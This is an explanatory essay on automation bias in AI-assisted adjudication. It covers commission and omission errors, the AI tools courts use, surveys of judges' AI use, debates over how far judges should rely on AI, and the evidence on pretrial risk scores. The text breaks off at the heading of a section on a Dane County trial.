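# Automation bias and human judgement in AI-assisted adjudication and remote hearings

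## What automation bias is and where AI enters a case

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what the output leaves out, when other available information should have prevailed. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. It now matters in law because adjudicators (judges, tribunal members, arbitrators and anyone else with authority to decide a dispute) use AI to score risk, search case law, summarise files and draft decisions. Many of them also hear the parties by video.

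The legal concern is that an adjudicator might adopt a machine's mistake that she would have avoided on her own, or attend less to the parties' evidence and arguments because she has already read a tidy summary of the case. The same tools can also make decisions faster and more often correct. These gains can occur alongside the harms, and the combined effect can look like simple improvement in the statistics.

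### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias takes two forms, and their standard names come from aviation research. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguishes commission errors from omission errors. A person makes a commission error when she follows an automated directive without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system did not detect it.

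Suppose a tribunal member reads an AI summary of a long asylum file. The summary gives the applicant's departure as March, but the interview record gives it as May. If the member relies on the summary and finds the applicant inconsistent, they make a commission error. If the summary is accurate but leaves out a medical report, and the member never opens the report, they make an omission error. This is much harder to catch afterwards because nothing in the summary is false.

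In Skitka's central experiment, 80 undergraduates used a simulated flight display. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive on another six.

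Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, catching about 59%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, catching 97%. (Skitka's own discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which does not match the average.) The aided students made even more errors when the aid gave wrong directives. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

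The students underestimated the aid's accuracy but still over-relied on it. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending responses. A judge's statement that she does not trust AI is therefore weak evidence about how she uses it.

Warnings also affect the two forms differently. In a second experiment, Skitka's group warned some participants about both kinds of error. Those participants followed fewer wrong directives than people with ordinary training (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many events that the system hadn't flagged. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

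Later researchers connected this work to an older literature on complacency, the failure to monitor a machine that usually works. In a review of both, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explained the two in terms of attention, arguing that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Researchers still define automation bias differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, limit it to errors from incorrect advice and attribute errors from missing advice to complacency. The broader definition, which covers both, suits adjudication better because a summary or search result can mislead by what it omits.

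It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a courtroom. A gauge in Skitka's simulation stayed in the red for ten seconds, whereas an adjudicator may have weeks, and two opposing parties with a strong incentive to point out what a summary missed. But the students could settle any doubt by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate, and a judge has no equally quick way to check whether a draft is right.

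### Anchoring and distrust of algorithms

Anchoring is the influence of a first number, draft or framing on a later judgement. It can happen without a machine, as when a prosecutor's sentencing demand anchors a judge. In the strict sense, automation bias occurs when people give an output weight, or stop examining the case themselves, because a system produced it. An experiment could separate the two by giving two groups of judges the same draft and telling one group that a clerk wrote it and the other that an AI did. If both groups move equally far towards the draft, anchoring is enough to explain the result. If the group told that an AI wrote it moves further, the label has an effect beyond anchoring. Only comparing judges who have an AI draft with judges who have none would not separate these explanations.

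Distrust of algorithms is the opposite failure. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is the neglect of automation that would have helped. The same judge can do both, ignoring a sound risk score in one case and adopting a flawed summary in another. Frequent disagreement with the AI does not show good judgement, because an override, meaning a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, helps only if the recommendation was wrong.

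### One case, from filing to reasons

AI can enter a case at several points, and the likely kind of error differs at each. In an invented example, the police charge a man with letting a fraud ring use his bank account. The systems described below are real, though no single court uses all of them.

The first decision is whether to release him before trial. In parts of the United States, the judge sees a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used instrument, calculates its scores from the defendant's age and criminal record. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, class such tools as predictive AI, which finds patterns in past cases to forecast new ones. They cite early American experience with risk scores as one reason US courts have adopted AI more cautiously than courts in Brazil and China.

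The next stage is legal argument, where AI is used for legal search. China's Same Type Case Reference system looks for similar past cases and can help generate a draft judgment. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is an AI feature inside a commercial research service. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and Westlaw's AI feature was the tool the judges most often reported using. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI's version did not exist.

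Before a hearing, the judge has to master the file. A language model assistant, a chatbot-like system that searches, summarises, translates or drafts text, can reduce hundreds of pages to two. In the same survey, a judge reported hearing from a colleague who had used AI to summarise the facts in a transcript, and the summary included a witness who had never testified. A careful reader can look up an invented witness, but a summary that omits a real witness gives the reader no name to check.

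If the defendant speaks another language, the judge may depend on machine translation or an automatic transcript. *UNESCO guidelines for use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that India's Supreme Court uses AI for translation and that AI-generated summaries are used in Argentina to make judicial decisions more accessible. Because those summaries are produced after the ruling, a bad one can mislead the public but cannot bias the judge who made the ruling.

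AI can also help write the decision. Drafting systems have attracted the most excited reporting, some of it wrong. Press stories in 2019 said Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims. Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied this in 2022 and said it aimed to automate procedural steps. The local court in Frankfurt tested Frauke, a system for its many nearly identical air passenger claims. Frauke extracts details such as the flight and the length of the delay from the pleadings and helps assemble a judgment from standard passages, while the judge decides who wins. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts there, announced a more ambitious tool in 2023. It would generate draft judgments in cases of drink-driving and assisting fraud, our defendant's charge. The judge would review the draft and remain responsible for the result. The Frankfurt and Taiwan designs both keep a human in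 the loop, meaning that a person must approve or can change the output before it takes effect. This does not ensure that the person would notice a bad draft.

AI can enter a case at the last step of arbitration by proposing an award. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator that does this in certain construction disputes, and a human arbitrator reviews the proposed award.

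If the case went on to appeal, software might also help sort it. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) describes two such systems. Brazil's Federal Supreme Court has used Victor since 2019 to help check whether appeals meet a threshold of general importance. Colombia's Constitutional Court has used PretorIA since 2021 to find information when it selects constitutional-rights cases for review.

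Risk scores, drafts and proposed awards give the adjudicator an answer, so commission errors are the obvious danger. Search, summary, translation and sorting tools affect what she sees, so omission errors are the larger worry. In the flight experiment, the aid led to errors when it gave no alert as well as when it gave bad advice. That finding gives little support to courts' tendency to regard the second group of tools as safer because they recommend nothing.

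### How many adjudicators use AI

The best figures on AI use in any judiciary come from the survey by Jaitley and colleagues. In December 2025 they sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in the United States. Daniel Linna, one of the two lead researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first study of federal judges' AI use to use a random sample.

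Of the 502 judges, 112 (22.3%) replied. Among them, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly.

The 61.6% figure is uncertain. When a later question asked what they used AI for, 51% of the judges who answered chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of these had earlier reported using some tool, seven of them rarely, five monthly and three weekly. They may not have counted an AI feature inside a research service as using AI, or they may use it too seldom to count. Either way, the answers suggest that between half and three-fifths of the respondents use AI at all. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. More than three-quarters of the sampled judges did not respond, and nobody knows whether they use AI more or less than those who did.

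The judges used AI mostly for research. Thirty per cent used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 1.8% used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, 4.5% to inform decisions and 1.8% (two judges) to make them. Use by staff was somewhat higher. 39.8% of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and several admitted that they did not know what their clerks did. One judge used no AI tools but received findings from a spouse who did. Judges can therefore receive AI output without using an AI tool themselves, and a survey of judges will tend to undercount such cases.

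International figures are older and less specific to judges. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, surveyed its network of "judicial operators" at the end of 2023. The 563 respondents came from 96 countries and included prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers as well as judges. Gutiérrez and Peralta report that 44% had used AI tools for work, half of them only monthly or once. UNESCO adds in its *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) that only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. The 44% covers all respondents, though people often quote it as a figure for judges.

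Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed judicial personnel in Colombia who had signed up for a 50-hour course on AI. About a third of the 1,391 people who responded at the start of the course used AI at work, as did nearly half of the 824 who responded at the end. The respondents were volunteers, and about two-thirds were staff rather than judges. More than 80% of the AI users relied on free versions of the tools, and the most common search was for case law.

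None of these surveys measures reliance. The Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* comes closest, reporting figures apparently from the UNESCO survey that 55% of respondents incorporated AI output in their work, typically after reviewing and editing it, and 6% used it without verification. Self-reports can reveal when people knowingly skip the check, but not when they check every sentence of a summary and never learn what it left out.

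### How a better average can hide over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI output in a case the person would have got right alone. An invented example shows why the usual statistics can fail to show it. A judge grants or refuses each of 100 applications, and we know the correct decision for each. The AI's recommendation is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

| | Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Correct overall |
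|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 63 (79%) | 12 (60%) | 75% |
| Judge with AI | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 82% |

With the AI, her overall accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, slightly better than the AI would have done by itself. But her accuracy halves in the cases where the AI is wrong. She makes 13 more correct decisions where the AI is right and six fewer where it is wrong. A court administrator who saw only the last column would call the system a success without seeing those losses.

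There were at least six cases of over-reliance, and there could be as many as 12. Alone, she was right in 12 of the 20 cases. If the six she still gets right are all among those 12, she has given up six correct decisions. If they are all among the eight she would have got wrong alone, she has given up all 12. Finding the true number would require knowing her unaided decision in each case, not just the totals.

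The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation, is no better a measure. With the AI, the judge agrees with it in 90 cases, of which both are right in 76 and both are wrong in 14. Working alone, she would have matched it in 71 (63 plus 8), so most of the agreement comes from the two reaching the same answer independently. Two other judges could have the same 90% agreement rate but differ widely in accuracy. One accepts all 80 sound recommendations and correctly overrides half of the 20 bad ones, so she is right in 90 cases. The other accepts all 20 bad recommendations and overrides ten good ones, so he is right in only 70. A rule that treated agreement above some level as a warning sign would not distinguish between the three judges.

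Comparing decisions made with and without the AI, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, exposes automation bias. Real courts can seldom make this comparison because most cases have no verified correct answer. Reversal on appeal is a poor substitute, since many losing parties never appeal and the appeal judges may be working from the same faulty summary.

The flight simulation did have an answer key, and its results follow the same pattern. Across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, and those without it averaged 83.68. Yet *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported that people without the aid outperformed those with it in a simulated flight task. The two results are compatible because the comparison depends on which events one counts. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, students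 averaged 83.03 correct responses with it and 71.85 without it. Subtracting these from the overall averages shows that, on the other 12 events, students with the aid averaged fewer than six correct responses, while those without it averaged nearly 12.

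## Three positions on how far adjudicators should rely on AI

Courts have almost no figures like those from the flight simulation, so people argue about AI in adjudication mostly from principle, experience and prediction. Some would keep AI out of framing the issues, weighing the evidence and giving reasons, which they see as the core of judging. Others would let AI help with any of that work, provided the adjudicator checks the output and makes the decision. The most permissive would let AI propose or even make routine, low-value decisions, with a human available to review them.

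Almost nobody in this debate wants a machine to have the final say over a party who objects. People disagree about how much AI can do before the final decision while still leaving that decision to a human.

### Keeping AI out of the core of judging

Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports on an article that Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote for *The Daily Telegraph*. He argues that judging involves more than analytical logic, because a judge's impressions and her moral and emotional responses are part of the work, and that AI cannot empathise with people and their failings. He therefore wants judges to check AI-generated material for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy. This standard is demanding because a judge can only tell whether a summary has lost the nuance of a case if she already knows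 the case.

Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, makes a related argument about doubt in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026). An AI tool quantifies uncertainty, but jurors have to consider the nature of their doubt and ask whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. Chakravarti thinks the fear of punishing an innocent person is an essential part of judging, so a tool that relieves jurors of it offers the wrong kind of help. Her argument is strongest in criminal trials and much weaker in disputes over facts such as whether a flight arrived three hours late.

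The legal version of this position comes from Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the UN's Human Rights Committee treats that right as absolute. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), Satterthwaite concludes that the right requires access to a human judge. This is her interpretation, since the wording of the guarantee does not mention humans.

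Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, leans towards the same view of the equivalent European right. In his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), he argued that a machine's training dictates its responses and that it cannot show mercy or sympathy, so it is probably not an "independent and impartial tribunal", though he said he could see both sides. Satterthwaite applies the right to small claims too. She does not think claimants should have to give up a human adjudicator, because a small sum can matter a great deal to them.

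A right to a human judge would not, on its own, keep AI out of framing and weighing, because a human could still sign a decision that software had largely prepared. Satterthwaite addresses this problem by arguing that it is extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist judges from tools that interfere in decisions. A summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead a judge to disregard it, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. She also cites a UNESCO warning that judges who get used to accepting a system's answer may end up explaining only why they departed from it, when their job is to explain the decision itself.

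Satterthwaite calls the usual reply, that the judge will check the AI's output, "the myth of verification". A judge cannot look inside an algorithm to see whether flawed data shaped its output, and if she repeats the tool's work by hand, she loses the time it was supposed to save. The second point is a strong reason to avoid AI summaries, because a judge can find their omissions only by reading the full file. It is a weaker reason to avoid AI legal search, because looking up ten suggested cases takes much less time than finding them.

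Satterthwaite also worries that judges who rely on AI may, over time, lose their capacity for research, drafting and even legal reasoning. Because AI systems work from patterns in past data, they may also keep the law from changing when a judge ought to depart from the usual approach. MLex's *Australian judge warns against AI use in decision-making* (2026) reports that Justice Emilios Kyrou of the Federal Court of Australia gave a similar warning about skills in July 2026, while accepting that AI can make court administration more efficient.

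Few people hold this position without exceptions. Sumption, quoted in Scottish Legal News, says AI can be invaluable for getting through the material in complex fraud cases, and he accepts its use for summarising. Satterthwaite says summaries are one way AI can steer a decision, but she does not call for a ban either. She accepts that the benefits may justify the risks in some courts, and gives the example of Brazil, where more than 80 million cases await judgment.

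The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal has gone further than either of them, announcing in late 2024 that its members do not use AI to write decisions or analyse evidence, because adjudication is a human responsibility. *Could Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Writing Improve Access to Justice?*, a post on the Canadian legal blog Slaw, starts from this announcement and argues against treating such bans as permanent.

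People who agree that a human must judge can still disagree about when judging begins. An AI summary of the evidence is preparation if judging begins when the judge weighs the evidence, but it is part of the decision if judging begins earlier, when someone chooses which evidence to show her.

### Letting AI help a judge who checks and decides

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, had a case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Dictionaries did not settle the question, so he and his law clerk, Alana Frederick, asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. He disclosed this in a 2024 concurring opinion, and Harvard Law School reported his later account at a panel there. Newsom reasoned that a model trained on millions of real texts might reflect how people use words, but he did not want judges to ask ChatGPT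 the question that the court itself had to decide.

This is a fairly cautious way to use AI, because the question was narrow, the judge had other evidence on it, and he told everyone what he had done. Even so, another speaker on the panel, Carissa Chen, gave reasons for doubt. She had put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found that the answers changed over time and with irrelevant context. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable.

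Frederick replied that prediction is the right tool for a question about ordinary usage, if the training data is good. Joel Erickson, who helped design Chen's experiment, also wanted to test the more general questions behind a final answer, but he expected the models to be unstable on those too. Newer models may be more stable than the ones Chen tested. However, a judge will usually ask only once, and she cannot tell from a single confident answer whether a slightly different prompt would have produced another one.

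Jesse Beatson's *AI-Supported Adjudicators* (2018), an essay that won a student prize from Canada's council of administrative tribunals, proposed that legislation should authorise tools that give tribunal members relevant information, but not tools that recommend an outcome. This would remove the most obvious source of commission errors but do nothing about omission errors.

Senior judges who support AI assistance tend to emphasise responsibility. In a Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) called human checking the first rule of using AI in the legal process. He said that lawyers who put their names to false material deserve the blame, whether it came from a pupil, a judge's assistant or a chatbot. He also listed the concerns of Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, who describes his own approach as relatively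 conservative. One concern is that chatbots answer with apparent confidence but readily withdraw or change the answer when challenged. If so, asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer.

Victoria's Chief Justice, Richard Niall, has ruled out "robo-judges" but sees significant opportunities in AI, according to *Wired for Justice* (2026), a Law Institute of Victoria podcast episode that also covers pilot projects in the state's courts.

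A rule that the judge is responsible assigns blame for the errors she misses, but it does not make her more likely to notice them. A better argument for assistance is that AI can improve a judge's own thinking, as Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, argues in *Invisible Judgments* (2026).

Dominguez Braswell describes a ruling as the product of dozens of "micro-judgments". The judge chooses which filing to read first, how to order the events and which facts deserve most attention. Each choice makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see, so much of the decision is made before the judge formally rules. She points out that these choices are just as invisible without AI, which weakens them as an argument for keeping it out. A law clerk reads the record, frames the issues, builds a chronology and selects the authorities for a memo. The judge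 absorbs the memo without examining each choice behind it.

She thinks AI could make some of these choices visible. Before offering any help, a system would ask the judge to frame the issue, then show the judge's version next to the parties' versions. If the judge's version followed one side's brief almost word for word, the judge could consider whether she had anchored on it. The system might also record the judge's first leaning and show it to her again at the end. If her finished analysis matched that leaning exactly, she could consider whether she had ever tested it. Other checkpoints would flag facts the judge was assuming without support in the record, or look for patterns across her earlier decisions.

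Dominguez Braswell acknowledges that the products judges now use mostly do the opposite of this. They produce the chronology, framing and research in seconds and present a polished answer, which she considers far more dangerous than invented cases. She has tried to build checkpoints with standing instructions and prompts, but finds that they work inconsistently. She also warns that a bad checkpoint could reinforce a judge's first instinct, and that courts would have to protect a stored record of a judge's leanings as carefully as draft opinions.

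She reports no test of such a system and says that designers should validate one before anyone relies on it. Her essay appeared on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools for legal research, although she spends much of it criticising how such tools work. For now, the essay shows that there are more options than using AI or not using it. A tool that requires judges to record their view before it displays an answer might affect them quite differently from one that displays its answer first, and researchers could test that.

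### Letting AI propose or make routine decisions

The first argument for relying more on AI is that it could reduce delay. In Durham, Vos suggested that injured claimants might prefer to have AI set their damages on well-established, mechanical principles rather than wait two years for a human judge to reach a similar figure. The option would be even more attractive if they could appeal to a human.

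He returned to the idea in Edinburgh the next year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he cited a report by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal group, which recommended that courts consider algorithmic systems for compensation claims. In Sydney he added share valuation in shareholder disputes. He also noted that eBay decides about 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. The comparison is limited, because someone who loses on eBay can still go to court.

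A post on Slaw argues that Canada's slow justice system already fails people with common legal problems, and that a blanket refusal to use AI could one day become irresponsible. It reports that parties at the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal waited an average of 200 days just to have their case assigned to an adjudicator. In one case, a bus driver alleged discrimination after the City of Ottawa dismissed him in 2014. The last oral hearing was in January 2024, and the tribunal ruled 15 months later, on a procedural motion that did not end the case. After a trial, parties wait an average of more than three months for a judgment in Ontario and more than five in the Federal Court.

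The post proposes a more modest remedy than Vos's. AI could help draft the reasons for a decision that a human has already reached, and the adjudicator would review the whole text and answer for it. The post treats using AI to analyse evidence as clearly problematic. It is therefore good support for the claim that delay does harm, but not for machine-made decisions.

The bus driver's case also shows that faster drafting alone might achieve little. The 15 months between the last hearing and the ruling were a little over a tenth of the time since his dismissal. A tool that wrote the ruling instantly would not have shortened the rest, unless adjudicators used the hours they saved to hear other cases sooner. AI can also add to courts' workload, and Vos accepted in Sydney that people now bring more cases because chatbots help them. He counts this as better access to justice, but says courts may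 need AI to process the extra work.

Vos would not let courts impose machine-made decisions on people. If a government uses AI to set someone's pension, that person can challenge the result in court, but they have no further recourse after a final judicial decision. He therefore wants fully informed consent, and legislation after a careful public debate. *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (New Law Journal, 2026) quotes him as saying that human judges "must be central" to final decisions affecting people's lives.

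Vos worries less about AI in arbitration. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, he reasons that commercial parties already choose the law and the forum for their disputes, so they may also choose a faster process. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator offers such a process for two-party construction disputes argued entirely on paper, up to a dollar limit. Vos was unsure whether that limit was $25,000 or $50,000.

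Much of what Vos says is prediction, and he does not welcome all of it. In Edinburgh he called it "inevitable" that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions, for basic economic reasons. In Sydney he predicted that a judge who receives 1,000 proposed decisions will end up approving them because of pressure on time and money. This is a significant concession, since human review is supposed to make AI proposals acceptable. If he is right, review will protect very few people, and parties will have to rely on consent and the right to appeal instead.

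Neither looks very secure. Vos himself expects that parties' agreement to machine decisions will "rapidly become automatic" once they see how much time and money they save. If a claimant needs the money this month and must choose between an answer in minutes and one in two years, her consent is not very free. Satterthwaite had such litigants in mind when she defended human adjudication for small claims. As for appeals, many losing parties never bring one.

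### Where the positions part

The three positions differ on five points. The most important is whether adjudicators catch the AI's errors. The case for assistance depends on their doing so, because a rule that judges must check the output is only a formality if they routinely miss errors. Satterthwaite and Vos both doubt that checking will work, but for partly different reasons. Vos worries mainly about volume and cost. Satterthwaite adds that judges may defer to the output almost without noticing, and that they cannot see some flaws however long they look. Courts could address the worry about volume by giving judges fewer cases, but that would not help with these flaws.

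A second dispute is about whether drafting records a decision or shapes it. Slaw describes writing as a loop in which the author knows what she wants to say, writes some words, finds them inadequate and starts again. In the post's view, AI would only shorten the middle step. The post borrows the idea of a "fourth party", which assists the adjudicator (the third party, after the two disputants) without taking over any essential part of her role. This works if the decision is complete before the writing starts, but a judge may discover while trying to justify a result that she cannot. A fluent draft could keep her from discovering this, because the justification would already be on the page. Satterthwaite points to a randomised trial in Pakistan, comparing judges with and without a purpose-built AI tool, as the kind of study that could reveal such effects.

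The positions also differ on whether being heard requires human attention to the whole case. Satterthwaite quotes a 2025 judgment of Pakistan's Supreme Court, which traced the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened". Sumption predicts that people will be less willing to accept an adverse decision if it seems to come from a machine. Vos expects attitudes to change. He said in Edinburgh that younger people care more about solutions than about the process behind them, and are not hostile to the idea of a machine deciding. Surveys could test these predictions about how litigants will feel.

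Responsiveness matters as well as litigants' feelings. It is how far a decision addresses the evidence, arguments and circumstances that the parties in the case put forward. A litigant can be satisfied with a quick decision that ignored her best argument, particularly if she never finds out that it did.

These writers have said much less about whether video weakens the adjudicator's attention. In a remote hearing, at least one participant attends by video or telephone. If impressions and emotional responses matter as much as Sumption thinks, anything that makes a witness harder to read could damage judging even where nobody uses AI. Vos attaches less importance to the setting. He chairs the committee responsible for online procedure rules in England and Wales, and he says that younger people do not think justice has to happen in "dusty court rooms". Neither man's view settles what a judge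 misses on a screen, or whether it would have helped her to decide correctly.

Finally, they disagree about whether procedure can protect the adjudicator's attention. Sumption wants courts to be open about any use of AI. Satterthwaite wants judges to control which tools their courts adopt, and to run pilots first. Dominguez Braswell would build the protection into the software. The Slaw post warns that prohibition can backfire, because a tribunal that bans AI but still rewards speed will tempt some members to use it secretly. They may turn to free chatbots, which could be much more dangerous than specialised tools provided by an employer. The post gives no evidence of secret use in tribunals, but the incentive is clear, and most judicial staff in Colombia who used AI relied on free versions.

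Disclosing the use of AI prompts the parties to look for mistakes, but this helps only if they have the time, the skill and a copy of the AI's output.

### An ideal judge or an overloaded one

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what to compare AI with. A Slaw post accuses critics of a "Nirvana fallacy", the mistake of comparing a real tool with a perfect alternative. Human adjudicators sometimes write extremely brief reasons or copy most of them from one party's submissions, and the post notes that members of Canada's refugee board once granted claims at very different rates. It concludes that AI should be measured against what humans in the system do today. Vos similarly warns against "illogically" holding AI to a different standard from people, who also make mistakes and have biases.

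This is a good reply to someone who rejects AI because it makes errors. It does not answer Sumption or Satterthwaite, because their main claim is about who decides. A more accurate machine would not satisfy a right to a human judge, even though human judges make mistakes. Vos uses both standards. He judges AI tools by how well they perform compared with people, but he would not let a court impose a machine's final decision even if the machine performed better.

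Experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, show that how AI compares with human judges depends heavily on the standard used. The University of Chicago's *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?* describes a lecture in which he compared human judges and AI models on the same legal problems. In a war crimes case with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant, the human judges were a little kinder to the sympathetic one, while the AI followed the law and ignored the difference. In a problem about which jurisdiction's law applied, the AI models applied the rules consistently and correctly, while the humans were inconsistent and sometimes made errors.

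This clearly favours AI if sympathy is a source of error, but Posner was less sure. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked his audience whether they would want them as judges. Chen found the models erratic, but she asked what ordinary words mean, while Posner's second problem had governing rules to apply. The two results need not conflict, because models might well be steady at one task and unsteady at the other. A court therefore cannot assume that consistency in routine cases will carry over to harder ones.

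Satterthwaite asks states to consider whether a simpler measure, with little or no technology, could fix the same problem at lower risk, a comparison the other side tends to leave out. An overloaded court might be able to hire more adjudicators or simplify its procedures, and AI should have to improve on those options as well as on the present delays. Brazil is unlikely to clear 80 million cases soon by hiring judges, but a few more adjudicators might help noticeably at the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, which by Slaw's count has since 2019 averaged fewer than ten decisions a year that settle whether someone suffered discrimination.

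## Do judges defer to risk scores?

Risk scores have the most evidence behind them of any AI tool in court. American judges have worked with them for years, and researchers can check the predictions against whether released defendants turn up for court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) focus on risk scores for this reason in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on AI and judging. It is much harder to measure whether an opinion is legally correct or an award of damages is the right size.

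They conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The studies show that judges often reject a score's recommendation, but they provide much less evidence about what judges do when the score is wrong.

### Judges without a score

The best-known evidence that unaided judges are inconsistent comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who in 2018 compared judges' pretrial release decisions with a machine learning model's predictions. They had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they used the courts' random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those released defendants indicates what the strict judges' extra detainees would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team simulated results under several assumptions.

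Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. The extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of risk, not just from the riskiest group. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

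Kleinberg's team also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. The model presumably applied the judges' own habits consistently, so much of the judges' error was probably inconsistency. In simulations, following the team's main algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no extra jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no extra crime. These simulations assume that courts obey the algorithm, so they don't show what would happen if judges saw its predictions and made their own decisions.

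Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's where they made such mistakes clearly improved outcomes, but whether replacing every decision did so depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

Judges also took shortcuts long before they had risk scores. Ebbesen and Konecni found in 1975 that judges setting bail claimed to consider many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule using only two factors best described how about three-quarters of the participants decided bail. A judge who follows a score may therefore be replacing one shortcut with another. To measure a score's effect, researchers have to compare judges who see it with judges who don't.

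### What the judge sees

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and has a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and nine factors from his criminal history, but not race or gender. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, combines the three scores with local considerations such as the county's resources to produce a recommendation.

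The recommendation is either a signature bond or cash bail. A defendant given a signature bond goes free after signing a promise to return, while one given cash bail must first deposit money with the court. Some defendants given cash bail pay at once and do not stay in jail.

The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to calculate them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that she also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer may tell her about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor may add details about the arrest. The formula uses none of this extra information, so a judge can have good reasons to depart from its recommendation.

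She also has reason to expect mistakes. In a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, Desmarais and colleagues found that the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who went on to misbehave than to one who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5. Even a tool scoring 0.73 ranks more than a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round.

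The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing in Dane County at which the PSA score seems to have decided the outcome. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. Court Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call", said he would go along with the PSA and ordered a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin reports that the man came to court two months later with no new crimes, but broke his promise in October.

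Using a score as one more piece of evidence when the rest is evenly balanced seems sensible. But over-reliance would be hardest to see in such cases, because either decision would have looked reasonable. Nobody can tell from the hearing what Asmus would have done without the printout.

### The Dane County trial

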